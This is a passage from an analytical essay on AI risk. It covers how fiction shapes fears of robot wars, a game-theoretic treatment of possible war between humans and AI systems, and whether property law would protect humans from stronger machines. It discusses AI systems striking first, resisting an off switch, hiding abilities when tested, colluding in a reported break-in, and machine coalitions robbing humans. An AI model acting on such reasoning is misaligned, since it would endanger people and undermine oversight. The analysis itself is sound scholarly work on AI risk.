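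Some critics think this explains most of the fear. *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* compares a special fear of AI and robots to a fear of ghosts. Reading human feelings into machines does help explain why people expect hatred, revenge or a wish for freedom, but it doesn't account for Omohundro's chess robot, which needs no feelings to resist being switched off. The same habit can also give false comfort, because someone who thinks a machine has to be angry to be dangerous may relax once they see that it isn't angry.

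### What makes a good film

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom suggested that people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films and novels, which would lead them to overestimate the probability of whatever makes a good story. He called this good-story bias, and one of his examples was human heroes driving off an invasion of robot warriors. He thought sudden extinction without warning might be much more probable, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Even in *Don't Look Up* (2021), which ends with a comet killing nearly everyone, the characters get six months' notice, and the film is about how they waste it.

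This was a conjecture, and Bostrom described research on how people perceive risk as "rather messy". If films make dramatic disasters seem too likely, they probably also make dull ones seem too unlikely. Correcting for this would move some probability from robot wars to dull disasters, and Bostrom thought it might raise the estimate of the total risk rather than lower it.

Yudkowsky (2007) complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he tried to talk about advanced AI, the first reply mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. He thought people were treating the films as historical examples, as if the events had happened somewhere else, even though they didn't believe them. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, for example, the date of Skynet's attack. He compared this reasoning to objecting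 to a plan because it had led to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri.

Even a careful novelist can't write a forecast, because a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in details such as what people are wearing, while a forecaster can list several outcomes and say how likely each is. Yudkowsky wrote a parody of a story told as a forecast, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

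He thought the greater harm was to the questions people ask. Machines keeping humans in pods is one of an enormous number of possible futures, and people need a reason to single it out before they argue about whether it will happen. A journalist who asks whether the future will be more like *2001* or *A.I.* has skipped that step. Starting from *The Matrix* also makes people imagine two armies and ask which will win, even though a very advanced system might leave no time for a fight.

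Yudkowsky admitted making the mistake himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character didn't exist. The story suggests that knowing about the problem isn't enough to avoid it, but his essay doesn't measure how common the mistake is or how far it shifts people's estimates.

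### Suspicion of outsiders

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that fear of AI comes from an older tendency he calls "othering". He says people who feel threatened often unite against whoever seems dangerously different, and refuse to trade, negotiate or exchange ideas with that group as they would among themselves. He thinks people now do this to AI, partly from prejudice against metal minds and partly from a fear of change, which is made worse by not knowing what future systems will be like.

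He adds that the fear could help to cause a revolt. If people refuse to give AI systems their freedom because they're afraid of them, and the systems are able to resent it, the result could be something like the uprising in *R.U.R.*

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that some differences are good reasons for fear. Worrying about Bob isn't prejudice if he likes to murder people and is about to gain a lot of power. Carlsmith also points out that people like Yudkowsky object to being killed, not to minds made of silicon, and are generally happy to care about the welfare of an AI system that can feel.

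As Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument, worried people fear future AI systems more than future humans for two reasons. They expect AI systems to be more likely to kill everyone, and to have goals that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both expectations are wrong and concludes that the extra fear must be prejudice. That conclusion depends on his reasons for rejecting the expectations, which are that companies will design AI to fit into human roles, and that law and self-interest will restrain it much as they restrain people. Carlsmith replies that a system can be trained to do a human job without having human values, and he doubts that the law would still protect people if machines had most of the physical power.

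Carlsmith seems right that calling a fear prejudice can't settle anything by itself. Anyone who uses the label assumes that the feared group is harmless, which is the point in dispute. As Carlsmith accepts, human history still gives a good reason to be careful, since people have often been wrongly sure that some group was dangerous.

Hanson's idea is more useful against the claim that machines would act as one side. People tend to see outsiders as all alike. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they united, but they don't think of themselves as a team. They have different interests, and anyone planning a coup would risk exposure with each new recruit. The same may be true of AI systems. Another commenter replied that this assumes many of the systems would be on the humans' side. The OpenAI agents in the 2026 break-in did cooperate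 readily.

### No villain, no date, no battle

Slow loss of control is hard to turn into a story. A city might let software schedule its hospital appointments, then decide which patients go first, then set the hospital's budget. Each change would save money and cut waiting times. Twenty years later, the council couldn't overrule the software because nobody who worked there would understand the budget any more. No one would have done anything wicked, and no one could name the day when the council lost control. A screenwriter would have to invent a villain or a dramatic event.

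E. M. Forster came close to writing this story in *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live underground and depend on a machine for everything, but even he ended it with a sudden collapse.

The number of routes to a disaster also affects how easy it is to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman noted that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome seem more likely if it comes from a chain of likely steps than if it can happen in many separate, individually unlikely ways. It is easy to picture a plan succeeding, but it might fail for any of a hundred small reasons. A robot war resembles a plan, in which machines have a goal and take a series of steps to reach it. A gradual loss of control could start in banks, armies or local councils, and picturing any one of these gives little sense of the total risk.

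People can still imagine it to some extent. Relying too much on machines was the best-known story in the British survey, though people may have thought of it as a worry about jobs and loneliness rather than a way for humans to lose their future.

### Whether a vivid danger is an unlikely one

Even if people fear robot wars because of films and mental shortcuts, the fear could still be justified. A film about a plane crash may make someone afraid of flying, but they would have to inspect the plane to find out how safe it is.

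Asteroid impacts, like robot wars, can sound like Hollywood plots, but that is a poor reason to dismiss them. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* both came out in 1998, and in *Armageddon* a crew of oil drillers saves the Earth. Yet asteroids are one of the best-understood threats to life on Earth, and one very probably wiped out most of the dinosaurs.

The shortcuts can also make people worry too little. People who have lived through small floods tend to treat them as the worst that can happen, and they build on flood plains. Nobody has lived through human extinction, so people have no real example to recall, and it can seem impossible. Films raise people's estimates of how likely a robot war is and the lack of any precedent lowers them, but none of the experiments shows which effect is stronger.

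The psychology does give us a reason to trust our gut feelings less. Films could make a robot war feel either likely or ridiculous, so neither feeling is much evidence.

### The dispute over *The Terminator*

People who worry about AI mostly hate the comparison with *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper has said it damages work on AI risk, because people picture armed robots that loathe humanity, and they decide the whole subject is ridiculous. In a 2018 interview, Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

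A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, thinks people who warn about AI should accept the comparison to *The Terminator*. Their basic worry is also the film's premise, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Skynet doesn't spontaneously hate people, though critics object to the comparison on the grounds that real AI wouldn't. In the first film it decides that all humans are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its makers panic and "try to pull the plug". skluug suspects that the critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives a speech calling humanity a plague.

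Skynet's motive seems close to the one Omohundro gave his chess robot, and people who call it hatred have misremembered the film. skluug argues that saying "it's not like *The Terminator*" can backfire. If an expert says this and then describes machines killing everyone, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood.

The comparison with the film fairly explains why a machine would turn on us, but it is a poor guide to what would happen next. The film shows a fairly even fight, and the machines never do anything especially clever. skluug concedes this, and says that a real superintelligence would be "worse than Terminator", since humans wouldn't stand a chance. Yudkowsky's objection applies here too. Once people have the film in mind, they argue about armies and resistance fighters, and forget to ask whether there would be two sides or any battles at all.

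Hanson raised another problem with dramatic warnings in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He feared that if many people warned of the danger too early, the public would come to see the warnings as scaremongering and take them less seriously when the danger was close. He thought then that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and this reason for keeping quiet is weaker if it arrives sooner.

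On the other side, skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who has said that the two asteroid films helped scientists win political support for tracking asteroids. A comet hitting Jupiter a few years earlier also helped. Astronomers could also propose a clear next step, buying telescopes to search for asteroids, while it is less obvious what a government should do about the threat shown in *The Terminator*.

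### Fiction and AI policy

An article in an American law review argues that science fiction is already distorting policy. It says that decades of stories about murderous computers and androids have encouraged audiences to view AI negatively, and that lawmakers should allow for this before they act. Its particular concern is with proposals to pause the development of advanced AI or to create a federal agency to license it. It argues that a pause might be hard to lift because people tend to prefer the status quo, and that licensing might slow innovation and make American companies less competitive.

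Lawmakers shouldn't write rules with Skynet in mind, and a law aimed at humanoid robots with guns would miss most of the relevant dangers. But the evidence that fiction turns people against AI is mixed, as the Delaware finding about science fiction fans suggests. The preference for existing arrangements can also work against regulation, because in a country with few rules on advanced AI, having few rules is the existing arrangement and may be just as hard to change. Films about robots don't change the costs of licensing or the dangers it is meant to reduce.

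## Why opponents usually bargain, and when they fight instead

Most conflicts of interest don't end in war, because fighting destroys part of what both sides want. Neighbours argue over fences, companies chase the same customers, and countries claim the same islands for decades, nearly always without shooting.

War is puzzling because two sides with a fair idea of how it would end could agree on something like that result in advance and avoid the damage of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon built a simple model of this puzzle for disputes between countries. Goldstein later applied the model to humans and AI systems.

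### The deals that beat a war

Suppose humans and an AI side dispute resources worth 100, such as computers, electricity and land. If they fight, the winner takes everything. The AI side wins with probability *p*, and the fighting itself causes losses of *a* for the AI side and *h* for the humans.

As an invented example, suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 100, and the AI side has a 40% chance of winning a war (p). Fighting would take 10 from the AI side (a) and 15 from humans (h). On average, war would leave the AI side with 40 minus 10, or 30, and humans with 60 minus 15, or 45. Both sides should therefore prefer a deal to war if it gives the AI side more than 30 and humans more than 45, which means any AI share between 30 and 55.

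In general, this range, which political scientists call the bargaining range, runs from p − a to p + h, with p counted in points out of 100. Its width is a + h, the two sides' combined losses from war (25 points here), so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

In Goldstein's version, war destroys a fixed fraction of the pot. His preprint misprints the upper limit of the range of possible deals. With even odds and a war that destroys a fifth of the pot, the printed formula would allow only one deal, in which the AI gets 40 percent. The correct range for the AI's share is 40 to 60 percent.

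The current division may fall outside the range. If the AI side held only 10 today, it would rather fight than accept that, but humans would still do better by handing over another 20 than by going to war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found this implication hard to reconcile with history. In the model, a side that knows exactly what its opponent will settle for would always rather concede that much than fight. But Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted.

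Fearon thought that sensible leaders could still go to war for two main reasons. They may disagree about how strong or determined each side is and have no believable way to settle the question, or they may see a deal that would suit them both but not trust each other to keep it.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the AI side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while humans still think its chance is 40%. The AI side now demands at least 60 and humans will concede at most 55, so this information failure leaves no deal that satisfies both.

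Fearon pointed out that the disagreement doesn't explain the war by itself. The AI side gives itself a 70% chance of winning and humans give themselves 60%, so at least one of them is wrong. Both would gain from sharing what they know. But each also wants a good deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and the other side knows this and discounts what it hears.

Sometimes the stronger side can't prove its strength without giving up some of its advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan, which went on to win, had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them this, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

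War can also break out when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose both accept that p is 40%, but humans don't know how much the AI side would lose by fighting. If it would lose 10, it will accept an offer of 30. If it would lose only 2, it will hold out for 38. An offer of 38 guarantees peace and leaves humans with 62. An offer of 30 leaves them with 70 if the AI side accepts and a war worth 45 if it refuses. The lower offer is better for humans on average if they are more than 68% sure that the AI side would lose 10. Humans could therefore reasonably accept a nearly one-in-three risk of war for the chance to keep eight more points.

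Goldstein thinks disagreements like these are especially likely with AI. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. Humans and AI have never fought a war, so neither side has a record to study. Engineers can't read a system's plans from its inner workings, and systems sometimes behave unexpectedly in new situations. A nerve agent wouldn't damage a data centre, and it is hard to guess how much other weapons would damage an opponent made of software.

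The outcome would therefore be hard to predict, but two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein accepts this and gives further reasons why their estimates might differ. Humans and AI systems may analyse evidence differently. Many people may also keep thinking of AI as a docile tool, so they would assume they were certain to win and see no need to negotiate.

The second reason seems stronger. The first could go either way, since today's language models learned largely from human writing and may reason about war much as people do. Humans can also run copies of many AI systems through thousands of tests, which generals can't do with an ordinary enemy. The tests are less useful if a system can tell that it is being tested and hides what it can do.

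An information failure also explains why a war starts better than why it continues, because both sides learn who is stronger by fighting. Powell cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, which found that after a few years the fighters usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. A robot war that began with a misjudgement might therefore be fairly short, unless something else kept it going.

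### A deal that won't last

In the first example, both sides agree that p is 40%. Suppose both also know that it will soon rise to 80%. War would then be worth 70 to the AI side, so humans could expect to keep at most 30, or as little as 5 if the AI side could dictate terms. War today is worth 45 to humans, so they do better by attacking now, unless the AI side can bind itself not to use its new strength.

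This is a commitment problem. Neither side has misjudged anything, and a lasting division on today's terms would be better for both than war. But once the AI side is stronger, nothing makes it stick to the old division. Fearon noted that the weakening side goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

An AI side that expects humans to attack also has a reason to attack first. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complained that writers on AI risk had worried about machines carrying out an assigned goal in a harmful way but overlooked the possibility that a machine might decide humans threaten its existence.

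Powell found that, roughly, a shift in power leads to war when it adds more to what one side could get by fighting than the two sides together save by staying at peace. This assumes both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present. In the example, what the AI side could get by fighting rises by 40 points, while peace saves the two sides 25, so humans attack. If p rose only to 60%, the increase would be 20 points, and the two sides could still keep a deal.

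Some historical evidence supports this idea. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting a weapon that would have changed the balance of power. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But powers often rise and fall without a war, and Fearon doubted that fear of Russia's growth was enough by itself to cause the First World War, though he thought it made German leaders more willing to take risks.

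Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power with AI:

- Systems improve predictably as companies train them with more data and computing power.
- Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew.
- AI systems may speed up AI research, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner.

The first two are weaker than they look. Predictable improvement is the easiest kind of change to bargain over, because both sides can see it coming and adjust the terms gradually. The evidence for sudden jumps comes from benchmark scores, and Goldstein himself argues that nobody can convert those into a chance of victory. A model could go from failing arithmetic tests to passing them overnight without becoming any harder to defeat. AI that speeds up its own development is the most worrying of the three, since it could produce a large, fast change.

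### Bargains over power itself

Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

Goldstein sees the same problem in two likely disputes between humans and AI systems, over whether the systems may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off switch. Whoever wins either dispute becomes stronger in the next one. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing even a little of it would let power shift slightly toward the systems.

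That seems too pessimistic, because a small shift in power may be safe. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two countries bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. If each small piece of land adds only a little strength, the countries never fight. One gives up land gradually, and at each step it is no worse off than if it had fought. Fighting breaks out only if some piece brings a sudden jump in strength, as a mountain pass might. In Powell's version, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, war is certain only if the jump adds at least 25 percentage points to the chance of winning.

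By this reasoning, humans and AI systems could bargain over self-improvement in small steps, though humans might be unhappy with the result. An off switch is harder to divide, like the mountain pass, because a switch that works on only half of an AI system's copies may be little better than none.

### The advantage of shooting first

Fearon compared another commitment problem to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, they end up worse off than if neither had.

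Suppose the AI side wins 55% of the time if it attacks first, but only 25% of the time if humans do. With the same costs as before, the AI side can expect 55 minus 10, or 45, from attacking first, so it won't accept a share below 45. Humans can expect 75 minus 15, or 60, from attacking first, so they won't concede more than 40. Both sides would still prefer many divisions to a war, but every division leaves at least one of them with a reason to strike first.

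Cyberattacks might create a first-strike advantage, since an attacker could disable the other side's defences before anybody noticed. But an AI system with copies in a dozen countries would be hard to destroy in one attack, which gives humans less reason to try. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages rarely cause wars on their own. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. The advantage mostly leaves less room for a deal, which makes other problems more likely to prevent one.

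An armed peace can also cost too much. If humans and AI systems had to keep guarding against each other, the expense would come out of the pot every year. In the main example, peace saves 25 points. If the two sides together spent more than that on guards, inspections and backup systems, and the winner of a war could stop spending, at least one of them would do better by fighting. Powell describes this as a separate cause of war that doesn't require a change in the balance of power.

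### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war would spread once it had begun. Most wars have limits. Armies spare some cities, leave some weapons unused and stay out of some countries, even when they have signed nothing. He uses this game to show why the limits can fail, with the payoffs multiplied by 100 here:

| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
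|---|---|---|
| **AI side fights a total war** | 10 each | AI side 30, humans 0 |
| **AI side fights a limited war** | AI side 0, humans 30 | 40 each |

If the AI side expects humans to hold back, it gets 40 by holding back too and 30 by waging total war. If it expects humans to wage total war, it gets 10 by doing the same and nothing by holding back. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, meaning sets of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Both players prefer the limited war, but each will choose it only if it expects the other to.

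The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can coordinate without talking by using focal points, options that stand out to everyone. Asked to name the same positive number without speaking, people tend to pick 1. In war, opponents can use a coastline or the line between nuclear and ordinary weapons as a focal point for limiting the fighting. Schelling thought such limits work best when they apply to both sides, so that each army spares the other's cities partly to protect its own.

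Goldstein argues that a war between humans and AIs could slide towards total war because it may lack limits that both sides recognise. The AI side may have no cities for humans to spare, and no civilians either if any copy of a system can join the fighting. Its data centres may stand in human cities, where humans can't bomb them without killing their own people. Weapons that humans regard as especially terrible may have no special meaning for software.

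Political scientists have doubted that this sort of game can explain much. Fearon thought two sides could solve it by talking, which AI systems do very well. But talking helps less with Goldstein's payoffs. A side that has already decided on total war gets 30 instead of 10 if it persuades the other to hold back, so it would promise restraint without meaning it.

The two sides are also more symmetrical than he suggests, because software needs chips, power stations and cooling water, all of which are in particular places. "We won't touch your data centres if you don't touch our hospitals" is an easy rule to understand. It might not hold, especially where a data centre and a hospital share a power supply, but both sides would have something to bargain with.

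### Whether there would be two sides

The model has two players, but a future conflict might have more. A reader of Goldstein's online introduction to the paper objected that neither humans nor AI systems were likely to be unified. Goldstein replied that the AI side doesn't need to include every system, only one system, or several acting together, that can gather enough power to compete with human states.

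In his account, AI systems could go beyond strikes, votes and shared funds and hack members as punishment for breaking the rules. Very large companies run by AI could also come to rival states. If AI systems that humans treated as slaves won a civil war, they would have their own state, and later wars could be between countries. The OpenAI agents in the 2026 break-in worked together without a government, but hacking together for a few days is very different from running a country.

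The reply answers only half of the objection, because humans are divided too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to rival countries and finds a significant risk that they will fight each other before one of them builds a superintelligence. Governments might also split in a conflict with AI systems, with some making a separate peace or siding with the machines against an old enemy.

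Leaders may also want a war that is bad for their country. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose to fight if winning would help it stay in office, even when the country would do better with a deal. Goldstein worries that politicians could blame AI systems for unemployment and attack them as a distraction. Some scholars explain Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands in a similar way.

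Divisions among AI systems can make war more or less likely. A deal with one group of systems doesn't bind the others, and a small group that rejects the deal can restart the fighting. But divisions make an attack harder to keep secret.

### Whether the sides could share

To reach a bargain, the two sides need something they can split. Final authority over the planet is harder to split than money or electricity. If the only possible outcomes are that humans rule or that machines do, the AI share is either 0 or 100, and both are outside the bargaining range of 30 to 55.

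Fearon thought that few disputes are over a prize that can't be divided. Countries can pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out building contracts. Powell argued that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. The two sides could hold a lottery in which the AI side has a 40% chance of winning everything. The AI side could then expect 40 instead of the 30 it gets from war, and humans could expect 60 instead of 45.

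The logic is correct, but nobody would hand over the world because they lost a lottery. Powell argues that the loser would refuse to honour the result, so he treats this as another commitment problem. For AI, it therefore matters whether a system's goal can be partly achieved. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can accept half the steel, but one whose only goal is complete control gains nothing from a half share.

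The AI systems Goldstein has in mind can anticipate what other agents will do, so they can understand an offer. Another reader doubted that an AI system could negotiate at all, and compared it to a hurricane or an asteroid. That comparison doesn't fit the systems Goldstein has in mind, and if an AI disaster did resemble a hurricane, it would not be a war.

### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein also assumes that the two sides have roughly equal power. Suppose instead that the AI side has a 99% chance of winning and would suffer war losses of only 1. It would then accept no less than 98, leaving humans with at most 2. If its chance rises to 99.9% and its losses fall to 0.1, humans can keep no more than 0.2. Both sides would still prefer some deal to war, but the AI side would give up almost nothing by fighting. A slight misjudgement, or the bother of dealing with humans, could be enough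 to make it fight.

This is why Goldstein leaves such systems out, comparing the situation to people and ant-hills. Against such systems, bargaining gives humans very little protection, and their survival depends on whether the AI side has some other reason to leave them alone. Today humans hold the stronger position and can shut down a troublesome system without offering it anything.

Rough equality between humans and AI might not last long. One reader rejected Goldstein's assumption that human-level power covers a wide middle range of what AI could become. If AI improves quickly, it could go from much weaker than humans to much stronger in a short time. This is a problem for his argument about shifts in power, because faster improvement gives a stronger reason to strike early but also shortens the period in which the two sides are evenly matched. However, a brilliant system without factories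 or weapons might take years to get them, so its military power might grow more slowly than its intelligence.

### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein calls the chance of war "significant" without giving a number, and proposes ways to reduce it, starting with better measurement. He wants tests of the abilities that matter in a war, more research into how AI systems work inside, war games, and AI systems that weigh evidence as people do.

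This should reduce misjudgements, but both sides would have to believe the results, and each would still have reasons to hide its best weapons. It does not address commitment problems. In the example where p rises to 80%, both sides know the numbers exactly, and humans attack because they know p will rise. Better forecasts of AI progress could therefore make an early attack more tempting.

His second remedy, a cap on how fast AI improves, addresses that problem directly. In the example, a cap that kept p below 65% would remove the reason to attack. Fearon noted that a growing power can gain by limiting its own strength, since this may save it from an attack, so an AI side might agree to a cap. But a cap would be hard to enforce, because competing companies and governments have strong reasons to cheat. Capping each system's intelligence also wouldn't stop an AI side from gaining power by running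 more copies or taking over more of the economy. Even so, a cap looks like the most useful of the proposed remedies, and it would work best if humans adopted it while they were still much stronger.

Goldstein also suggests ways to create the symmetry that focal points require. Humans could give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that any war could focus on its borders. Designers could keep military systems separate from civilian ones, or give AI systems bodies that certain weapons could harm. He borrows another idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that countries publish price lists for destruction. A list for an AI war might match each human city with a particular group of computers.

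A price list carries little risk, and it could be useful if both sides took it seriously. Giving AI systems territory is a much bigger gamble. They would have a base that humans don't control, which could cause the sudden jump in power that makes war more likely. Territory would also help them unite, which another of Goldstein's proposals is meant to prevent. He suggests building AI systems with many different designs, so that they struggle to coordinate, and encouraging each to feel loyal to an existing country. He takes this from Schelling's observation that a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't organise. But it is also harder to make peace with divided AI systems, because nobody can sign an agreement on behalf of them all.

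His last group of remedies would give AI systems a stake in peace. One is trade backed by property and contract rights, which he and Peter Salib have studied with a separate game. Another is political participation, either as citizens of existing democracies or in a democratic state of their own. He bases this proposal on the finding that democracies almost never go to war with each other.

That finding comes entirely from human countries, and scholars disagree about what explains it. Voting also works badly for software that can copy itself. If each copy had a vote, a system could win an election by renting computers to run more copies. But if all the copies shared one vote, millions of capable workers might have less say than a village. Either way, humans would have to decide how much power to hand over before they knew what the new voters would do with it.

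## Whether law and property would protect humans from stronger machines

Bargaining protects humans only while they can inflict serious losses on machines in a war. Hanson, the economist who thinks people fear AI partly out of prejudice, argues that humans could be safe for much longer, because machines would need laws against theft for their own sake. In "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says people should worry less about what future robots want and more about whether humans and robots share a legal system.

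### Hanson's argument

Hanson asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. They would want good work, low prices and little risk of being robbed or killed, and hardly anyone would look up how the locals answer survey questions about their values. People choosing somewhere to retire would care less about work but just as much about being robbed. Hanson thinks humans will be in the same position as those retirees once robots are vastly more capable than humans.

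His argument has four steps:

- Humans will still own things when machines outperform them at work.
- Machines will need law to keep the peace among themselves.
- If the same law covers humans, robbing humans will make every other owner less safe.
- Humans can therefore live on what they own, like retirees in a foreign country.

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, argues that when robots do all the work, people will have to live on assets such as shares, patents and land. He thinks the economy might then double every month, and that asset values would grow about as fast. At that rate, $1,000 in assets would become about $4 million in a year. But people who started with no assets would gain nothing from this growth, and Hanson says that those without assets, insurance or charity could starve. The poorest half of the world's people own only about 2% of its wealth,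 so property would give them very little protection unless others shared.

The day after the 2009 post, Hanson wrote *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* to defend the step about robbery, because his readers kept asking why robots wouldn't exterminate everyone. He asks what would happen if short people killed all the tall people tonight. They could probably do it, but blond people might be next week's victims, and nobody would know where the killing would end. Planning the first massacre would also make the next one easier to organise. If the victims live and work among everyone else, they will hear about the plan early and can suggest a different group to rob.

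A simple calculation shows how much AI systems would have to fear for their own property before it made sense to leave human property alone. Suppose humans own 2% of all wealth and AI systems own the other 98%. If the AI systems took the human share and divided it in proportion to what they already had, each would become about 2% richer. But if the robbery created a more than 2% chance that each system would later lose everything, each would be worse off on average. In general, the robbery is a bad bet if the risk it creates is larger than the human share of wealth. A smaller share therefore takes less fear to protect, but robbing a tiny group may also frighten the other owners less.

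The four steps do not include robots sharing human values. Hanson says that if robots get what they want mainly through trades that others agree to, humans needn't care much what robots want. He allows for small effects, such as robots crowding your favourite hiking trail, and for two larger ones. Robots that can vote might overturn the law, and very unhappy robots might revolt. Otherwise, a machine that only wants paperclips can earn money and buy them. But it must care about its future and respond to incentives, because a machine that would rather kill people than own anything has no reason to respect property.

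### Property without any need for humans

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, a post last edited in January 2026, applies the argument to a world in which machines don't need humans for anything, and humans do no work and live on their investments. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) relies instead on the gains from contracts and trade between humans and AI systems. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in AI progress.

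The property in Alaska is worth roughly a trillion dollars, and Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take it, since they could change the constitution or easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would then wonder whose property was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. Secure property is therefore a Schelling focal point, and each owner has a selfish reason to defend it.

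His example of what happens without it is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks took over industry and seized farmers' crops. Assadi says in his interview with Daniel Filan (2026, episode 48 of the podcast AXRP) that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain all of the decline. The Bolsheviks also robbed the people who grew the food and ran the factories. Robbing people who produce nothing would discourage work only if the workers expected to be robbed next.

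Filan similarly objects that machines could agree to take property only from those who do nothing useful, so any machine with a job would feel safe. Assadi replies that every machine may be out of date one day. He imagines three kinds of AI system, of which the weakest still does some useful work. Those systems know that better ones will eventually replace them, leaving them, like humans, with savings and no job, so they would be foolish to help set up a rule that lets others take property from those who do no useful work.

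This is a good reply, but it depends on AI progress continuing. If progress ever stops, the most capable systems at that point will have no successors to threaten them. An ageing system might also hand its property to a newer one with the same goals, and then it would have no retirement to protect. Or AI systems might stay useful by being upgraded indefinitely. Assadi raises this possibility himself and asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too, but Filan points out that software is much easier to inspect and modify than a brain.

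Assadi accepts that machines might settle on a different rule, such as a single superintelligent system owning everything. If one system could kill everyone and rebuild the economy alone, it would have no other owners to reassure, and the argument would fail completely. Assadi thinks this would take an explosion in which AI rapidly improves its own software without new chips, and he puts the chance of that at 5–10%, partly because recent progress has relied on more chips and data. But he calls the measurements behind such estimates extremely noisy.

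Another possibility is that only machines with superhuman skill at working together own property. Assadi replies that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, and the man is still safe from it. But both live under a government that is stronger than either of them, and if machines were much better than humans at organising, they might be the government.

He also thinks property rights would give companies a commercial reason to make AI systems safer. If an AI system could demand wages, its maker would need to train it to want to pay back the cost of building it. But a system trained to be loyal to one company might not care about anyone else. Giving AI systems property also makes them richer, which speeds up the kind of shift in power that can lead humans to attack early.

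### Whether machines would learn to respect property

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, argues that respect for property is a cultural invention. People adopted property law, contracts and banks because these made it easier to work together, and only later came to feel that breaking the rules was wrong. Assadi points out that many hunter-gatherers have the opposite rule and require a skilled hunter to share his kill. If he refuses, others mock him, then shun him, and may eventually murder him.

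If people respect property because it is useful, AI systems facing the same problems could come to respect it for the same reason. Barnett distinguishes ordinary theft, which police and courts can punish, from a mass seizure of one group's wealth, which only a widely shared norm can prevent. He thinks that people protect old people's property partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and that AI systems could develop a similar norm about less capable agents.

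One critic replied that most people never consider robbing their neighbours, let alone calculate whether they would gain from it, because they care what people they respect would think of them. Perhaps one person in a hundred lacks this feeling, and the other 99 will punish that person even if doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. If nearly everyone lacked it, police and judges would need watching too, and nobody could be trusted to watch them. A large enough group could then drop any norm as soon as its members would gain from doing so.

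Barnett thinks this gives too much weight to instinct, since dishonesty spreads quickly whenever it works, as it did when students found they could cheat with ChatGPT. He adds that machines would have less reason to harm humans as humans became weaker. In the same way, most people today never think about hunter-gatherers, who control no major government and so can't get in anyone's way.

Hunter-gatherers are a poor example, because farmers and states have taken most of the land they once used. If property is an invention, machines can change it. People can learn to respect property, but for most of the human past the best hunters had to give up what they caught. Machines could just as easily invent a rule that excludes idle human owners.

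### One law for machines and another for humans

Hanson's argument works only if humans and machines live under the same law. Machines may well need laws against stealing from each other, but those laws don't have to cover humans. In the American South before the Civil War, courts protected a planter's land and cotton while allowing him to own people. Denying property to enslaved people didn't lead planters to think their own was unsafe.

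"Only AI systems can own things" is also a very simple rule. A reader of another Hanson post, *Retiring Humans*, objected that robots would have a pretty clear characteristic to coordinate around. The short people in Hanson's story have to worry about what comes next because height is an arbitrary place to draw the line. The line between humans and machines is much clearer. A machine can become outdated but can't become human, so a coalition of machines could rob humans and believably promise to stop there.

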